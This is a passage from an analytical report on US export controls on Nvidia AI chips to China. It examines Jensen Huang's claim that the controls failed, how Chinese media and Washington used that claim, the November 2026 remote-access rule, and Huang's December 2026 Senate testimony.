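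The licences for the H20 in summer 2025 were a partial test of Huang's view. If American restrictions were the main obstacle, Chinese companies should have started buying again, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the new licences. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Beijing also warned state-linked firms against buying Nvidia's products and urged them to buy Chinese ones, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*.

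In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). To collect its share, the government routed the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States and charged a 25% import tariff.

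In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia had forecast no revenue from them for the following quarter, but they brought in $2.4 billion, so Huang's "zero" was wrong for those three months. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said without explaining why that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had left them out of its forecast.

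Beijing's import limits are a likely reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is nearly three quarters as many cards as Huawei shipped in all of 2025, and the H200 is the better chip. Beijing did let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, presumably because they needed them.

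Huang sees Beijing's refusal as consistent with his claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he told Ben Thompson in March that he was "not surprised" by it, because China naturally wanted its own technology to develop. He said that while Nvidia was away, Huawei had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chip companies went public. On this account, the controls gave Chinese companies time to grow until Beijing could do without Nvidia.

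Supporters of the controls can argue that Beijing had wanted to replace American chips since at least 2015, and would have limited Nvidia's sales as soon as Chinese companies could supply enough chips, whatever Washington did. Until then, on this view, American chips would have helped Chinese developers build better AI.

Both accounts fit what happened, because Washington reopened the market only after three years of controls, and nobody can know what Beijing would have done in 2025 if Nvidia had never left. But the refusal weakens the case for lifting the controls now, because by November 2026 Beijing was protecting Huawei's home market itself, and more American licences wouldn't have changed that.

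### Whether a stronger Huawei makes the policy a failure

Supporters of the controls judge them by how much compute China has and give much less weight to Nvidia's market share. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, opened the Senate Banking Committee hearing of 3 December 2026 by saying that the AI race is "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

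In a July 2025 interview with CNN, Huang said that Americans didn't need to worry about the Chinese military using American chips, because it couldn't rely on a supply that Washington might cut off at any time. That may be true of weapons, which armed forces have to maintain for decades, but it is less convincing for research, where a few years' use of a supercomputer can be enough. His point also undermines his platform argument, because if the risk of a cut-off keeps the Chinese military away from Nvidia, it gives Beijing a reason to keep Chinese companies away too.

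Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued the opposite in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's efficient models didn't make the controls pointless, because companies that learn to get more from each chip tend to use the savings to train more capable models, so the number of chips still matters. This is a good answer to Huang's observation that Chinese AI research had continued. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the controls, as Nvidia does in lifting them.

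Huang answered this position in prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him as warning against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". He argued again that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

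The comparison with 5G works only in part. Huawei used a large home market to become a leading supplier of mobile networks abroad, but at the time it could buy chips from TSMC and had enough equipment to export. In 2026 it couldn't supply enough AI chips even to Chinese customers.

In March, Thompson raised a more careful version of the worry with Huang, that China might eventually build a rival to CUDA if it had plenty of electricity and enough older-generation chips. Huang agreed and added that open models would spread Chinese technology abroad. Companies in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States already use Chinese models, and if developers build those models around Huawei's chips, Huawei becomes a more attractive supplier in those places too. McGuire's and Epoch AI's numbers describe Huawei's position in 2025 and 2026, so they don't refute this. Heim, who criticized Nvidia's report,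 also thinks that "there are good arguments against export controls".

American policy has since adopted some of Huang's language but not his test. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and said that the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, data centres abroad need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned customers. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is using the American platform, as Huang wants, but BIS restricted the practice because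 it gives China more compute.

Huang now accepts part of the official aim. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he repeated that the world should build its AI on American technology, but he also said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. If Nvidia has to hold its best chips back from China for a time, someone must decide for how long, so Huang's remaining disagreement with supporters of the controls is largely about how far behind China should be.

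## How the statement was used in Chinese media and in Washington

On the afternoon of 21 May 2025, the day Huang called the controls a failure, the state-owned China Daily ran the headline "US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief". Beijing was already objecting to American chip policy that week, and could now cite an American chief executive who also thought it wasn't working. In Washington, the administration reopened H20 sales that summer and H200 sales the following winter, then tightened the rules again in November 2026.

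### What China Daily reported and what it left out

The article by Ma is only five short paragraphs long, so it is easy to compare with what Huang said that week.

| Huang in May 2025 | China Daily |
|---|---|
| The export control was a failure | Quoted word for word |
| Nvidia's share fell from nearly 95% to 50% | Reported |
| The assumptions behind the AI diffusion rule were flawed (a separate answer) | Merged into the same argument |
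| Researchers who can't get enough Nvidia chips use "the second best" | Left out |
| The H20 ban and the write-off | Left out |
| Chinese developers should build on American technology | Left out |

Ma ends by stating, without attributing the claim to Huang, that the controls forced Chinese companies to buy from designers such as Huawei, and adds that these companies are spending heavily on supply chains that don't depend on the United States. Huang had said something close to the first part. But without his remark about the second best, readers would think the policy had only helped Chinese industry.

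The China Daily article's more important omission is Huang's purpose. He wanted to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform, and so dependent on an American company, a dependence Beijing had long been trying to avoid. Readers learned that a prominent American shared Beijing's low opinion of the controls, but not that he wanted nearly the opposite result.

The omissions may not have been deliberate. Reuters had merged the same two answers, and China Daily may have followed its report. Any item that short will also leave out most of a long press session.

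### The Commerce Ministry and later coverage

On Monday 19 May, two days before Huang spoke, China's Commerce Ministry called US policy "overreaching" and "bullying". A CNBC report, reposted as Newsio's *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia’s China market share*, places the ministry's statement after Huang's remarks, which could make it look like a reply. The ministry was complaining about American restrictions on Chinese chips, including their use inside China, not about Nvidia's lost sales.

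Huang was on good terms with both governments at the time. According to the same report, he had told senior Chinese officials in April that Nvidia would "unswervingly serve the Chinese market", and told lawmakers in Washington that China was "right behind us" in AI.

When Huang's "zero" remark became public in October 2025, the Chinese business outlet Caixin ran it under the headline "U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says". The headline omits that Beijing contributed to the collapse by warning state-linked firms against Nvidia's products.

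A year later, Tao and Chi (2026) interviewed Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, for the state-run Global Times article *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. Xiang said Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington eased its restrictions, because more developers were adapting their software to Chinese hardware. This is Huang's feedback loop, but benefiting Huawei instead of Nvidia. In September, Huawei had moved CANN, the software platform for its Ascend chips, to community-driven open-source development, which should make it easier for outsiders to improve. Xiang accepted that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware, but said many tasks that only run a finished model don't.

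That article's headline was soon out of date. Nvidia's board had accepted Huang's resignation and said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate him, but he was back by 28 November, when The Star published *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026).

These few articles show how some Chinese outlets presented Huang's claims, but not how widely Chinese media repeated them or whether the claims changed anyone's mind.

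### How far Washington adopted the argument

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated Huang's platform argument bluntly in July 2025, when the administration said it would allow H20 sales again. He said in a television interview that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He also stressed that the H20 was well below Nvidia's best. Lutnick therefore accepted Huang's reasoning about developers but not his complaint, made in May, about having to sell weaker chips in China.

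Huang had access to the administration. He accompanied Trump to the Middle East the week before Computex, and Trump called him a "friend" on the trip. Nvidia also gave the administration its report on Huawei that year. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said he believed Nvidia had contributed $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, but denied paying $1 million for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

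This does not prove that Huang's argument decided the matter. The same administration had stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and it had other reasons to allow H200 sales. An official could support them for the government's share of the proceeds, or to improve relations with Beijing, without accepting Huang's argument about developers and platforms.

*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), transcribes Elizabeth Warren's opening statement at the hearing, which makes a more specific claim about Huang's influence in Congress. She said that Congress had tried to restrict chip sales to China in the previous year's defence bill, and that Huang "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won". Warren is one of his strongest critics and didn't explain how he did it. If she is right, his influence in Congress was greater than the "failure" remark alone would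 suggest, because lobbyists can block a provision without persuading the public.

Other members of Congress blamed the administration. After House members questioned Huang in private on 1 December 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked in a statement why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications" (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He also asked why officials hadn't told Nvidia about their concerns over Megaspeed.

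Some Republicans also pressed for tighter controls. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott told Huang that Republican Senators McCormick, Banks and Ricketts had export control legislation that belonged in the annual defence bill, and that he hoped Huang would support it. Warren said she was also working to pass such measures.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access was the clearest sign that the administration's policy had moved away from Huang's position. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips, wherever they put them. The rule extends the licence requirement to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes this as "a logical extension of existing controls".

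The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", either at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The Chinese internet companies that imported about 10,000 H200s each could therefore own many more chips at home than they could rent from a single foreign site without a further licence.

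The other main provisions are:

- **Existing customers.** Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. BIS will consider applications case by case.
- **An exemption for recommendations.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This could matter a good deal to ByteDance.
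- **Five countries.** The separate licence requirement for exports covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.
- **Chip design.** The rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere by showing that the chips fall outside the controls.

The rule also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had said 18 months earlier that it would not enforce. But the licence requirement for the five countries does part of what the diffusion rule would have done, on a smaller scale.

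The effects quickly reached Nvidia's supply chain. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean business outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they couldn't fill existing orders.

BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement for BIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, so Lutnick's department may have lost some control over the policy.

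China's Commerce Ministry opposed the rule on 17 November. It said Washington had departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders and was disrupting the global chip supply chain.

### Huang's testimony of 3 December 2026

PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) covers Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee. The hearing's formal subject was the oversight of export controls.

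Huang's written statement is much milder than his remarks of May 2025. He still holds that the world should build its AI on American technology, but he doesn't say that the controls failed or mention Huawei or Nvidia's market share. He calls export compliance "essential to protecting national security" and says that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully. He lists new compliance posts, a board committee on national security and export controls, and a technology called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling. He also admits that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

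The statement does not retract Huang's criticism of the controls. A company can comply with a rule it thinks is bad, and the statement acknowledges "earnest policy debates" over how to deal with China. Two days earlier, in his prepared remarks to the House committees, Huang had still compared the restrictions to the American mistake over 5G. He probably left the criticism out because the senators were asking whether Nvidia had respected the controls, and attacking the controls would not have helped his case.

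Under questioning, Huang repeated part of his old argument, telling Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, that older generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that she called this "totally unacceptable". He had asked for more in Taipei, where he complained about the cost of selling weaker products. A White House spokesman told the same reporters that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, which is close to the second principle in Huang's statement.

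Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, pressed him on that principle, asking why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed when American companies wanted the same chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it, according to Decoding Fox News. That is a normal commercial answer, but it is hard to reconcile with his written position that America should always get the most advanced chips first.

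### Warren's charge that he lied

Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his chip sales to China. She gave three examples that concerned chips:

- He had said Americans didn't need to worry about the Chinese military getting their chips. Warren said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including some to Chinese military companies.
- He had said there was no evidence of smuggling. Warren said the New York Times had already put the story on its front page.
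- He had said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Warren said that some of them were now reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai.

The first claim is partly a prediction about what the Chinese military would choose to rely on, and it may be a poor prediction without being a lie. The second claim was that there was no evidence of diversion. Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, so the question is what he knew in 2025. Warren told him "there is no way that you didn't know that" (Boniello 2026, *‘You Are Under Oath!’ Warren Warns Huang Repeatedly in Heated Exchange*). Gioino reports that, according to a government timeline, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the same month Huang denied any evidence of diversion and called the controls a failure. The request makes his denial look careless at best, but it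 doesn't show that he had heard about the request before he spoke.

Huang did not concede the third point. He told Van Hollen that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with its shipping records and found no evidence to support the claims. He also said Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from media reports. Nvidia's site checks therefore could not rule out diversion through affiliates it didn't know about. Huang said Nvidia had not yet reached any conclusions about the reports of Blackwell chips in China.

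Warren did not include the "failure" remark among the lies. It is a judgment about policy, and Huang seems to have believed it. The smuggling denial did help his case, though, because in May 2025 Nvidia benefited if Washington thought the controls were useless but companies were obeying them. Evidence of widespread smuggling would have supported the claim that chips were getting past the controls, but the obvious response would have been stricter enforcement, which is roughly what BIS chose in November 2026.

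After the hearing, Warren said Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would start asking the committee's other members about a criminal referral. Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026) links the accusation to his statements about Megaspeed. A referral would only ask the Justice Department to investigate. An official there told Mollman and Feldman that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important.

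Some of the missing evidence may come from the government. Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of the letters in which BIS told companies that particular shipments needed a licence. Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December.
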